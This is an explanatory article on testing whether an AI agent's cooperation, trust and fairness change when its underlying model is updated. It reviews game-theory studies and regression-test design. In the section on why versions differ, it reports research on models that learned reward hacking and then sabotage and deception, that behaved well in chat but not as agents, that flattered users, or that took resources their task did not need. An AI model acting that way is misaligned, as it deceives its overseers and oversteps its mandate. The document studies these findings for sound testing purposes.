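# Testing for changes in an AI agent's cooperation, trust and fairness when its model is updated

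## Deployed agents, model updates and regression tests

Many companies use AI agents for ongoing jobs such as answering customers, booking meetings or chasing late payments. An agent is software that uses a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue or answer a text, to choose each step. The company that runs the agent (the operator) usually rents the model from another company (the provider), and new models come out every few months. When the operator switches to a new model, the agent keeps its job, its name and its access to the same people, but it can treat them differently. It might give way less often in a dispute over a shared resource, or accept a stranger's claim that the old version would have checked. Testing for such changes means recording how the old version behaved toward others, putting the new version through the same situations,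 and deciding whether any difference is real and whether it matters.

### What a deployed agent consists of

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is everything except the model. The model takes in text, returns text, and keeps nothing between calls. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the harness runs the tools that the model requests, keeps short-term and long-term memory, passes messages between the agent, its users and other services, and logs every step. For example, when a scheduling agent moves a meeting, the model only writes a request to move it. The harness carries out the request in the calendar and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.

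For testing, it helps to split the harness up a little. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, writes an agent as

$$A = (\pi, \mathcal{T}, \mu, \omega)$$

where $\pi$ is the standing instructions (role, goals, rules), $\mathcal{T}$ the set of tools, $\mu$ the language model with its version and settings, and $\omega$ the logic that governs the order of steps. A model update replaces $\mu$ and leaves the instructions, tools and logic alone. Memory has no symbol of its own here, but it also survives the swap, with an odd consequence: the new model starts work by reading notes that the old one wrote. If the old version noted that a certain customer always exaggerates, the new version inherits the opinion.

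In practice, an operator who updates the model by changing one line of code may also change several other things about the agent. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, calls the move from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 "mostly drop-in", but some things do change. An older tool for operating a computer now returns an error on most platforms. An instruction to answer without deliberating, which Fable 5.1 usually followed, did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort and above (effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers). If the agent previously used a different model, Opus 5.5, and the developer never set the effort level, it will now run one level higher.

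Tests should therefore cover the whole agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. In an interview that Marshall (2026) draws on in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, says he expects the harness to affect results more than the choice among current top models. If he is right, a published test of the bare model is a weak guide to how an operator's own agent will act. The comparison also needs a baseline, which is a record of how the old version behaved in the same harness.

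### How the model changes

The simplest case is when the operator chooses to upgrade because the new model is better or cheaper. The code change can be as small as replacing `claude-fable-5-1` with `claude-fable-5-2`, but the work around it is larger. Marshall reports an October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In it, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working system within the past year while keeping the application around it. Of those, 70% needed a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and only 13% found the swap close to a configuration change. For 45%, performance dropped and the application needed rework, or the company went back to the old model. These answers are about performance, so they don't show how the new models dealt with people.

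Operators often have to change models because the provider is retiring the old version. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its generally available models, three for specialized variants, and sometimes as little as two weeks for previews. In June 2026 it announced that the GPT-5 version dated August 2025 would shut down on December 11. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice. Developers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 were told on September 30, 2026 that it would be retired on November 30, after which requests fail. Both are pinned versions, dated model names that the provider says will keep pointing to the same model. Pinning protects an operator from unexpected model changes only until the version is retired. Anthropic has historically deprecated most models around a year after release, according to its *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*.

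Operators also change models through fine-tuning, which is further training on their own examples. Marshall reports that Ren Zhang, PayPal's head of AI product, told an audience in October that the company had decided to fine-tune less, partly because the work has to start over with each new model. OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned version when it shuts down the underlying model. An operator who then fine-tunes a new base model changes both the model and the training at once, so a change in the agent's behavior could come from either.

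Finally, the model can change while its name stays the same. Chishti (2026) writes in *Test Before You Deploy* that providers update hosted models without explicit version changes. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that engineers who put language models in charge of industrial equipment pin the model name and log it with every decision, since cloud models may change without notice. Providers also announce some changes that take effect without any change to the operator's code, so an operator who misses the notice runs a different model under the old name. Google Cloud, for example, offers names that automatically switch to each new stable model. Google switched one such name, `gemini-flash-latest`, to Gemini 3 Flash Preview in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Requests for a specific version can also be redirected.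 Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13 and has routed requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash since October 8.

Bhardwaj illustrates the danger with a support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after a silent update. The team finds out from customer complaints. Customers may not complain about a change in social behavior, because someone who gets a slightly worse deal from the new version has no way of knowing what the old one would have offered.

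### Regression tests, and why a rate replaces pass or fail

In software engineering, a regression occurs when a change made for another reason breaks something that used to work. Programmers check for regressions with a stored set of inputs and expected outputs. For example, after rewriting the discount rules in an invoicing program, a programmer reruns the stored invoices and compares the totals with the earlier ones. Any difference is either intended or a fault. Anthropic distinguishes regression tests from capability tests, which start with a low pass rate and show what an agent is learning to do. A regression suite should pass nearly 100% of the time, so that a drop means something has broken. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends freezing such a suite and rerunning it automatically whenever the model, prompt templates or underlying documents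 change.

Comparing outputs exactly does not work for agents. A language model usually picks each word at random from a range of likely ones, so the same request can get different answers. *Chronicle* (2026) points out that runs can differ even when temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, is zero. The agent's tools may also read data that has changed since the last run. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its programming interface, and Google deprecated it in July. Tests can instead check for a property of the answer and ignore the wording. The frozen suite in the *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* looks for problems such as new factual errors or weakened refusals.

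That helps with wording, but the agent may still show the property in one run and not in the next. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds at a task in 75% of attempts, and so succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time ($0.75^3$). A failure is even more likely across a whole suite. If an agent has a 90% chance of passing each of twenty independent tests, and each test is run once, it will pass all twenty only about 12% of the time ($0.9^{20}$). A rule that every test must pass would therefore raise an alarm in roughly seven out of eight runs, even if the agent had not changed.

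The remedy is to run each test many times and compare rates. Bhardwaj sets the old and new definitions of a regression side by side:

| | Ordinary software | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| A test passes if | $f(x) = y$ | $P[f(x) \models \varphi] \ge \theta$ |
| A regression is | $f'(x) \ne f(x)$ | $p_{\text{new}} < p_{\text{base}} - \delta$ |

On the left, the program $f$ must return exactly $y$ for the input $x$, and any different output from the changed program $f'$ counts as a regression. On the right, the output must have the property $\varphi$ in at least a share $\theta$ of runs, and a regression is a fall of more than $\delta$ in the share of runs with that property, from $p_{\text{base}}$ to $p_{\text{new}}$. The operator must choose the margin $\delta$ beforehand. Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for cases with too few runs to tell. This improves on pass or fail because a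 single run can go well or badly by chance.

### Social dispositions

A social disposition is an agent's stable tendency to act toward others in a certain way in a given kind of situation. It shows up as a distribution of behavior, so a rate is the natural measure. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They turned items from psychological questionnaires into about 2,300 scenarios, each with two possible courses of action, and asked 25 models for advice on them. A second language model, the judge model, matched each reply to one of the two actions without rating how good the reply was. The measure is the share of 20 replies that recommend the action showing the trait, such as the empathetic one.

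Two of their results matter for testing an update. The models' descriptions of themselves predicted their advice poorly, and models that endorsed thinking before acting often recommended the impulsive option. Asking a new version whether it is cooperative therefore doesn't test whether it cooperates. The 20 replies to a scenario also tended to match, with average agreement above 91% even where human raters were evenly split. This suggests to me that repeating one scenario reveals little about a tendency, and that a test needs many different scenarios of the same kind. My reading would be wrong if advice and action differ a lot here.

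A disposition differs from a capability, which is what the agent can do. *SocialEval* (2025), a benchmark of social intelligence, tests cooperation as a skill, along with leadership and persuasion. A high score shows that a model can cooperate, but not whether it will. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a coordination game in which the players do best by taking turns, and models can state this solution but still fail to follow it when they play.

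People can easily mistake a change in tone for a change in disposition, because tone is what they notice first after an update. Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, separate style, which is how an agent sounds, from stance, which is what it recommends, refuses or disputes. They built seventeen characters on one model, with identical tools and memory settings, and compared a skeptical character with a warm, earnest one. Asked about a coworker who keeps taking credit for the user's work, the two sounded different, but both recommended a calm, direct conversation and offered nearly the same script for it. Only the skeptic added that the user should document the evidence and then go to a manager. That addition is a difference in stance, and a reader struck by the two voices could easily miss it. The comparison rests on a couple of matched prompts,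 so it illustrates the distinction but doesn't show how common such differences are. An update could also make an agent's stance harder while leaving its tone just as courteous.

A single act is not enough to establish a disposition, because an agent that refuses one request to share a resource may have had a good reason or may have sampled an unlikely reply. Brennan and Cheong add that consistency does not mean doing the same thing everywhere, since a warm agent should answer a grieving user differently from one planning a trip. An agent might share readily with colleagues but rarely with outsiders, and both tendencies could be stable.

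Three dispositions matter most in office work:

- **Cooperation** is taking the option that benefits the group at some cost to oneself. A scheduling agent gives up its own manager's favorite hour so that six other people can attend.
- **Trust** runs in two directions. An accounts agent receives a message saying that the director has approved a payment, and either pays or looks up the approval. The other direction is whether people can rely on the agent: it promised a colleague the figures by noon, and it either sends them or does not.
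- **Fairness** is treating like cases alike. A support agent offers the same compensation for the same late delivery to a curt customer and a charming one.

### Why an upgrade test can pass while these change

Anthropic gives a sample test for a support agent handling a refund. It checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, processed a refund of no more than $100, sent a confirmation and closed the ticket within ten turns. A judge model checks for empathy and a clear explanation. Suppose the old version refunded $60 to everyone with a given complaint, while the new one refunds $90 to customers who threaten to leave and $30 to those who ask politely. Every run would still pass, and if the two groups are the same size, the average refund would be unchanged. The test misses the unfairness because it grades each conversation separately and never compares how customers are treated.

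Changes in trust can look like improvements. OpenAI advises customers to compare outputs, latency (the time to respond) and cost before switching models, and Anthropic tells them to rerun their own tests and take new baselines for cost and latency. If an accounts agent becomes more gullible and stops looking up approvals, it makes fewer tool calls, so it finishes sooner and costs less to run. When every test payment is genuine, it also gets the same results as the earlier version.

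Providers' notes on new model versions are useful to developers, but they include little about how an agent will treat the person on the other side of a negotiation. The behavior changes in Anthropic's guide concern thinking, the use of helper agents and limits on output length. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* covers topics such as progress updates, writing style and file edits. A provider could hardly know how an agent will treat people in every harness its customers have built.

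Overall scores can also hide changes. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models on judging whether a document answers a search query, and counted the cases where an older version agreed with the human label and a newer one did not. With one prompt, the move from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 produced a regression rate of 6.7%. Chishti found that tests aimed at particular risks can expose losses that overall metrics miss. Work that *CASPER* (2026) builds on proposes testing at a level between overall scores and individual cases, by grouping related cases into slices and checking each slice for a drop. For social behavior, a slice might be all disputes with colleagues or all requests from new customers.

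Social behavior is also hard to test with a suite that should pass nearly every time. An operator may want an agent to give way in a scheduling conflict about half the time, so neither giving way nor holding firm is a failure in any single case. Bhardwaj's rule also checks only for a decrease. That works for task success, where more is always better, but more trust is not always better, nor is more cooperation if the agent gives away what its operator needed. A test of these dispositions therefore has to detect increases as well as decreases.

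## How far social behavior has moved between released versions

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step. The June version also answered sensitive questions and opinion surveys less often, a change that is closer to a shift in disposition than in skill.

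Later researchers compared more versions and tried to separate real change from chance. *The Moving Target* compares three successive generations in each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five tests related to trustworthiness. Over 36,000 scored answers, the average change from one generation to the next was well above what chance alone would produce. Behavior can also change while the model's name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. Over many turns of chat, the model did more harm than good in the first test and more good than harm in the second.

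Neither of these covers cooperation between parties whose interests conflict. For that, the largest comparison comes from experiments with economic games.

### Cooperation in 25 models

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, for 51,906 trials and about 827,000 decisions. Ten of the games test cooperation, and four of those are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Most games ran for ten rounds, and the models were told this in advance and shown the full history. The options were labeled with neutral letters so that a model couldn't choose "cooperate" just because the word sounds good.

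The table lists Affonso's figures on three measures for each product line, in percent, from the older version to the newer. The cooperation rate is the share of decisions in which the model cooperates. The reciprocation rate is how often it cooperates right after its counterpart has cooperated, and the forgiveness rate is how often it cooperates right after its counterpart has defected.

| Product line | Cooperation rate | Reciprocation rate | Forgiveness rate |
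|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini → 4.1 Mini → 5 Mini | 50.3 → 38.5 → 6.3 | 67.2 → 62.9 → 10.5 | 18.3 → 5.6 → 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano → 5 Nano | 15.1 → 1.5 | 35.0 → 2.1 | 5.9 → 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 → 5.3 → 5.4 | 53.7 → 23.0 → 48.4 | 72.2 → 34.0 → 64.8 | 1.5 → 1.8 → 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → 2.5 Flash → 3 Flash | 8.3 → 28.5 → 56.8 | 12.5 → 54.0 → 83.6 | 6.1 → 11.1 → 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro → 3.1 Pro | 56.2 → 35.7 | 77.5 → 62.8 | 2.8 → 0.4 |
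| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | 69.0 → 70.9 | 88.7 → 91.7 | 8.8 → 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | 70.4 → 71.5 | 90.4 → 92.8 | 4.1 → 4.5 |

Affonso's main finding is that cooperation by OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while cooperation by Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Anthropic's four larger models stayed between 69.0% and 71.5%. Skill at the games varied much less. In coordination games, where players only need to match each other's choices, all 25 models scored between 0.62 and 0.85. An operator who compared versions on strategic skill would therefore have found little difference between them.

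The reciprocation and forgiveness rates show how each version responds to its counterpart's behavior. The larger Claude models come close to tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the counterpart's last move. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano defect almost regardless of what the counterpart does. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but almost stopped forgiving. After a counterpart's defection it cooperated 0.3% of the time, compared with 11.1% for its predecessor. The cooperation rate alone would show only an improvement. Llama 3.3 70B was the oddest of the 25, because it cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), so a counterpart could gain by defecting.

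Trust varied about as widely as cooperation. On an index from 0 to 1, based on games in which a player hands over money and hopes to get some back, GPT-5 Nano scored 0.03 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.66. Affonso concludes that cooperation and hard bargaining are separate traits, since a model that cooperates 70% of the time doesn't demand less in a negotiation. The evidence for this is limited, because the bargaining figures come from games between models. Only the 16 mostly cheaper models played those games, and none of them cooperated 70% of the time.

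### How well the figures hold up

The fall from 50.3% to 1.5% compares models that differ in size as well as generation, because GPT-5 Nano is smaller than GPT-4o Mini. Within the mini line the fall is from 50.3% to 6.3%, and within the nano line it is from 15.1% to 1.5%. Both falls are still large, and the collapse in reciprocation confirms them. OpenAI's full-size models, however, went from 53.7% for GPT-4.1 down to 23.0% for GPT-5.3 and back up to 48.4% for GPT-5.4, and the 95% confidence intervals for the first and last of these overlap. An operator who went straight from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 might have noticed little, while one who also used GPT-5.3 would have had two big changes in opposite directions.

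Cooperation rose across Google's Flash models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated about 20 points less than Gemini 3 Pro, and their intervals do not overlap. Such variation within a provider makes it hard to accept Affonso's claim that the provider is the best predictor of cooperation. Cooperation ranges from 1.5% to 53.7% across OpenAI's models and from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's, so knowing the provider is little help in predicting the next version's cooperation unless the provider is Anthropic. The comparison between providers is descriptive and involves no formal test.

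Affonso wrongly warns that an organization moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently". Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 6.3%, so defection rose from 49.7% to 93.7%, which is less than double. The number 33 comes from dividing GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate by GPT-5 Nano's. Ratios like this, including the "48-fold" range across all models, become very large when the smaller number is close to zero, so differences in percentage points are safer.

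Another problem is that the models did not all face the same opponents. The 16 cheaper models played each other as well as scripted strategies, with five trials for each combination of game and opponent. The nine frontier models played only the scripts, with one trial per combination. Pooling 56 to 90 cooperation games per model still gives usable averages, with a margin of roughly 6 to 10 points either way. But a single ten-round game is very weak evidence of how, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 treats one particular kind of opponent.

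The difference in opponents can also distort comparisons between the two groups, because a model that reciprocates will cooperate more when it meets more cooperators. After the first round, the cooperation rate is

$$c\,r + (1-c)\,f$$

where $r$ is the reciprocation rate, $f$ the forgiveness rate and $c$ the share of rounds in which the counterpart has just cooperated. For Opus 4.6, $c$ was 72%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheaper model, it was 50%. If Opus 4.6 had kept its own habits but faced a $c$ of 50%, its cooperation rate would have been about 54%, including the first round, in which it always cooperated. Its lead over Haiku (39.8%) would then shrink from 32 points to 14. This probably corrects too much, since some opponents cooperated with Opus precisely because Opus had cooperated with them. Still, a good part of the gap that Affonso attributes to Anthropic's training seems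 to come from the opponents. Comparisons within a row of the table are much safer, because the models in each row played under the same design.

The formula also shows why a middling cooperation rate can mislead. Haiku's 39.8% is an average of 68.5% after cooperation and 5.1% after defection, so it doesn't reflect a steady, moderate tendency to cooperate. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tests about a dozen models and finds none with a prisoner's dilemma cooperation rate between 20% and 50%, the range that studies of people report. Every model either cooperated far more than that or did not cooperate at all. Replacing one model with another could therefore move an agent from one extreme to the other.

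### The last round

Affonso's most useful result for an operator may be how models act in the final round of a game of known length, when a player can defect without fear of retaliation. People usually cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1% of ninth rounds and none of the tenth, which was the last. GPT-4.1 fell from 47.1% to 1.5%, while Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed, going from 55.6% to 56.9%. Office work includes similar situations, such as the final invoice from a contractor the company won't hire again.

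Anthropic's models were less steady in final rounds, where Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 32.2% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 58.9%, although their overall cooperation rates differ by only two points. An operator who compared only the overall rates would have missed this change. Affonso suggests that the Claude models cooperate to the end because training has made cooperation a goal in itself, but concedes that they may not reason backward from the final round.

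A second comparison shows that last-round behavior also depends on the situation. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two generations of Claude, Gemini and GPT play a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted counterparts. Before the game, each model was told whether its counterpart had a cooperative reputation, a competitive one or none. After each round, it saw a picture of the counterpart's face showing an emotion such as joy or regret. The script was either generous, rewarding cooperation and tolerating some defection, or extortionate, cooperating just enough to keep the other side hopeful.

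With generous counterparts, Claude 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the counterpart had a good reputation, but Affonso measured 0% last-round cooperation for Gemini 3 Pro. The two experiments differ in length, in the cover story, in what the models knew about their counterparts, and possibly in the exact Gemini 3 model. Last-round defection therefore does not seem to be a fixed property of Gemini 3 that an operator could rely on. De Melo and colleagues add that a counterpart who knows which model runs an agent could time its own defection accordingly.

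Average cooperation changed less between the two generations than in Affonso's small models. Claude 3.5 cooperated 56.8% of the time and Claude 4.6 56.7%, while GPT rose from 42.9% with GPT-4o to 54.4% with GPT-5.2. The response to the counterpart changed more. The older models cooperated with generous counterparts about 74% of the time. The newer ones did so 91% of the time, but cooperated with extortionate counterparts only 18% of the time. The older models also cooperated more with counterparts whose faces showed cooperative emotions, but on average the newer ones did not. The comparison is less clear because the newer models had to explain every decision, while the older ones did not in the main runs.

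The newest models in these two experiments are Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither experiment includes Fable 5.2 or Gemini 3.8 Flash, so an operator moving to one of those models can't take its cooperation rate from these results.

### Judging how other people cooperate

Agents also assess others, for example when they rate a contractor or summarize a complaint about a colleague. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) studied such judgments with 43,200 prompts and 21 models. In each prompt, one person either helps or refuses to help another, and the model must judge the first person good or bad. The prompt also includes the model's earlier opinion of the person who needed help.

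Nearly all the models rated helping a good person as good and refusing to help one as bad, but their ratings differed for people with bad reputations. Suppose a colleague refuses to cover a shift for someone who never returns favors. Older and smaller models tended to judge only the act, so they rated the colleague worse. In most model families, newer and larger versions were more likely to accept the refusal because they took the other person's reputation into account. As in Affonso's OpenAI series, version and size change together, so it isn't clear which one caused the difference.

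There were exceptions to the general trend. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B leaned toward a rule under which even helping a person with a bad reputation earns a bad reputation. Llama 3.3 70B went further than the trend, approving of refusing to help such people and disapproving of helping them. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also judged quite differently from each other, even though they come from the same company, which states similar ethical goals for both.

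Pires and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 individuals who judged each other by these rules. When everyone shared the same reputation records, individuals cooperated about 51% of the time if they judged only the act, and about 75% if they also excused refusals to cooperate with people who had bad reputations. The rule closest to that of Llama 3.3 70B gave 96%. But when individuals kept private opinions, cooperation fell almost to zero under Llama 3.3 70B's judgments and held up moderately well under Claude 3.5 Haiku's simpler rule. The same update could therefore help a company whose agents share one record of each counterpart but harm one whose agents keep separate records. Because the percentages come from a simulation, they shouldn't be taken as forecasts for an office.

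The same instruction in the harness can also affect models differently. When told in the prompt to promote cooperation, all the models tested moved toward judging only the act, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B moved a lot and Qwen 2.5 7B much less. An instruction tuned on an old version may therefore be too weak or too strong for the new one. Nearly all the models also judged people somewhat differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested, so these judgments are a matter of fairness too.

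Findings on moral values more generally are mixed. Kaplan reports that Naser (2026) traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) gave short moral scenarios to models on six platforms and found mostly stable profiles, with a few exceptions. Either way, moral judgments are weaker evidence about an agent than its actions are, since a model's judgments of other people, like the self-descriptions that Taubenfeld and colleagues tested, may be a poor guide to how it acts.

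### Why versions differ

Developers change many things at once between versions, including the training data, the size of the model and the rewards used in later training. Even when behavior has clearly changed, it is hard to tell why from comparing the finished models. Researchers have proposed several causes, some better supported than others.

One possible cause of changes between versions is training models to reason at length before they answer. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven copies of one model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each copy received 20 tokens per round and could put some into a common pot, which grew by 60% and was then split equally. The copies could also join a group whose members paid to reward or punish each other. Four conventional models gave 13.7 to 18.7 tokens on average and never free-rode, which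 was defined as giving five tokens or fewer. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave 5.4 tokens on average and free-rode 69% of the time, and o1-preview gave 9.2 and free-rode 51% of the time. One of o1-mini's explanations was that giving nothing would maximize its payoff because the group had no way to punish it.

The results for a third reasoning model, o3-mini, don't fit the idea that reasoning itself destroys cooperation. Its average contribution rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Free-riding went from 7% to 0% to 30%, so high effort made the copies more erratic without lowering their average contribution. The high-effort figures come from a single run, as do those for o1-preview.

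A cleaner test is to switch reasoning on and off in the same model. In Affonso's games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended reasoning and 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it. These differences are much smaller than the changes of 20 to 50 points between some versions. Reasoning itself therefore does not seem to be the main cause of those changes, at least in these games, though the training that produces reasoning models might still change how they treat others.

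When cooperation rises after an update, the new version may just understand the situation better, with no change in disposition. De Melo and colleagues also gave their models a "harmony game", in which cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they tried to match a competitive counterpart. The newer ones always cooperated, and they still did better than the older models when the researchers cut the newer models' reasoning short. Some of the older models' defections in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore have been mistakes.

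Affonso favors reward signals as the explanation. After a model has learned from text, developers train it further by rewarding some answers over others, and each company rewards different things. This would account for the consistency of Anthropic's larger models, but Affonso acknowledges that such data can't identify the cause. There is better evidence that rewards can have unintended social effects. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and it partly blamed the flattery on a new reward based on users' ratings. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which a model that learned to cheat on its rewards in coding tasks also became more prone to sabotage and deception elsewhere. Further safety training made it look well behaved in chat, but it kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent. Neither example measured cooperation with a counterpart,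 so the link to the changes in the table is plausible but unproven.

The best causal evidence concerns side effects of narrow fine-tuning, because researchers can train the same model with and without the suspect data. Betley and colleagues (2026), whose work Kaplan summarizes, trained a model to write insecure code and found that it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The effect was slight when they presented the same code as teaching material. Kaplan himself fine-tuned two small open models on mixtures of correct and subtly harmful medical advice, then asked them whether they would take resources or powers that their task did not require.

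The models took the extra resources more often as the share of harmful advice in their training data rose. Compared with a version trained only on correct advice, Llama 3.1 8B declined them 19 percentage points less often when three quarters of the advice was harmful, and 31 points less often when all of it was. For Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning switched off, the drops were 30 and 43 points. This pattern is hard to explain except by the training data. Training on correct advice did not make either model more self-interested, but it did weaken their refusals of harmful requests, in Qwen's case with reasoning off. So even harmless training data can change behavior the operator didn't mean to change.

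These results apply most directly to operators who fine-tune models themselves. Kaplan advises them to fine-tune twice, with and without the questionable part of the data, to separate its effect from that of fine-tuning itself. It is much less certain how far the results explain changes in commercial models, because both test models have fewer than ten billion parameters, the training data was deliberately harmful, and Kaplan did not test any provider's update.

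## Deciding what counts as a regression

Before testing a new version, the operator should write down which of the agent's behaviors must stay the same, which may change and which should change. Once the team has seen the results, it can easily explain a difference away, especially if the new model is cheaper and the team wants to switch.

For example, a procurement agent at a packaged-food company might buy spare parts and packaging for the production department from twelve regular suppliers. Real agents already do such work. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) mentions that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. *Flowr* (2026) describes a supermarket agent that weighs suppliers' quality history, reliability and price, and drafts orders for a person to approve.

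Some of the procurement agent's decisions affect people outside its department. When a part is scarce, other departments ask production to give up some of its stock, and the agent decides whether to agree. Suppliers sometimes ask for payment before delivery, which is a form of credit because the company loses its money if the goods never arrive. When several suppliers could fill an order, the agent chooses how to divide it among them.

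The operator doesn't mind if the new version writes shorter messages or looks up prices in a different order. It wants the agent to keep sharing stock about as often as before, but it wants two faults fixed. The old version sometimes paid in advance when the company's own records contradicted the supplier's story, and it favored long-standing suppliers over newer ones with equally good offers.

The table turns these wishes into measures, each with a direction and a limit. The figures are illustrative.

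| Behavior | Measure | Old version | Wanted direction | Limit for the new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing scarce stock | Requests granted when the other department needs the part more | 60% | No change | 55% to 70% (may fall by 5 points or rise by 10) |
| Sound credit | Advance payments approved when records support the request | 80% | Same or higher | At least 75% (may fall by 5 points) |
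| Unsound credit | Advance payments approved when records contradict the request | 20% | Lower | At most 10% (must fall by 10 points) |
| Dividing orders | Gap in order share between an old and a new supplier with equal offers | 12 points | Lower | At most 5 points |

Cooperation, measured here by stock sharing, may therefore fall by at most 5 points. It also has an upper limit, because an agent that gives away too much stock could halt its own department's production line. A true sharing rate of 52% would be a social regression. If the new version still approves 20% of the unsound requests, nothing has become worse, but the operator hasn't got the improvement it wanted and must decide whether to update anyway.

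A test that ignores whether a change is for better or worse would flag improvements as regressions. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a test that raises an alarm when a model's scores on some behavior shift by more than a chosen tolerance. They compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, which translates much better. The test correctly detected a change in nearly every run after only 100 samples, but most operators would welcome that change.

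Two-sided limits like the one on sharing also have a mathematical form. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express them as a band:

$$P(\text{success}) \propto \sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\;\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper limits of the band, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and $a$ sets how steep it is. The probability of acting well is high inside the band and falls on either side of it.

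The width of the band depends on the situation. In the paper's example, a system that likes red must choose the pot with more money. Even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice if the red pot holds \$100 and the blue one \$101, but only a strong preference does if the blue pot holds \$200. Similarly, mild favoritism toward old suppliers will show only when two offers are nearly equal, so the test of how the agent divides orders should use equal offers.

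### The oracle problem

Nothing in the table shows that 60% is the right amount of sharing. Testing an ordinary program requires a test oracle, which *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) defines as a mechanism for determining whether the output for a given input is correct. Arithmetic can serve as the oracle for an invoice. A request to share stock has no such reference answer, and two experienced buyers might decide differently. This lack is called the oracle problem. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, consider it especially acute for agents, because the same request can have several equally acceptable responses.

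Metamorphic testing is one way around the problem. It compares the answers to related inputs without deciding whether any single answer is right. A tester could give the procurement agent two equal offers, swap the suppliers' names and see whether the same name gets the larger order both times. This works well for fairness, which is a matter of comparison. It is little help in judging the right level of cooperation, since an agent that refuses every request treats all departments alike and would pass.

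Another approach is to define a neutral point. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) rates cooperativeness from −3 to +3. At −3, an agent refuses joint work even if its survival depends on cooperating. At 0, it cooperates when joint work raises the expected value of the outcome and declines otherwise. At +1, it accepts small losses to accommodate a partner, such as swapping into a slower shift and missing a minor bonus. The questions cover supplier relations, where an agent can err by refusing to coordinate or by absorbing a supplier's failures.

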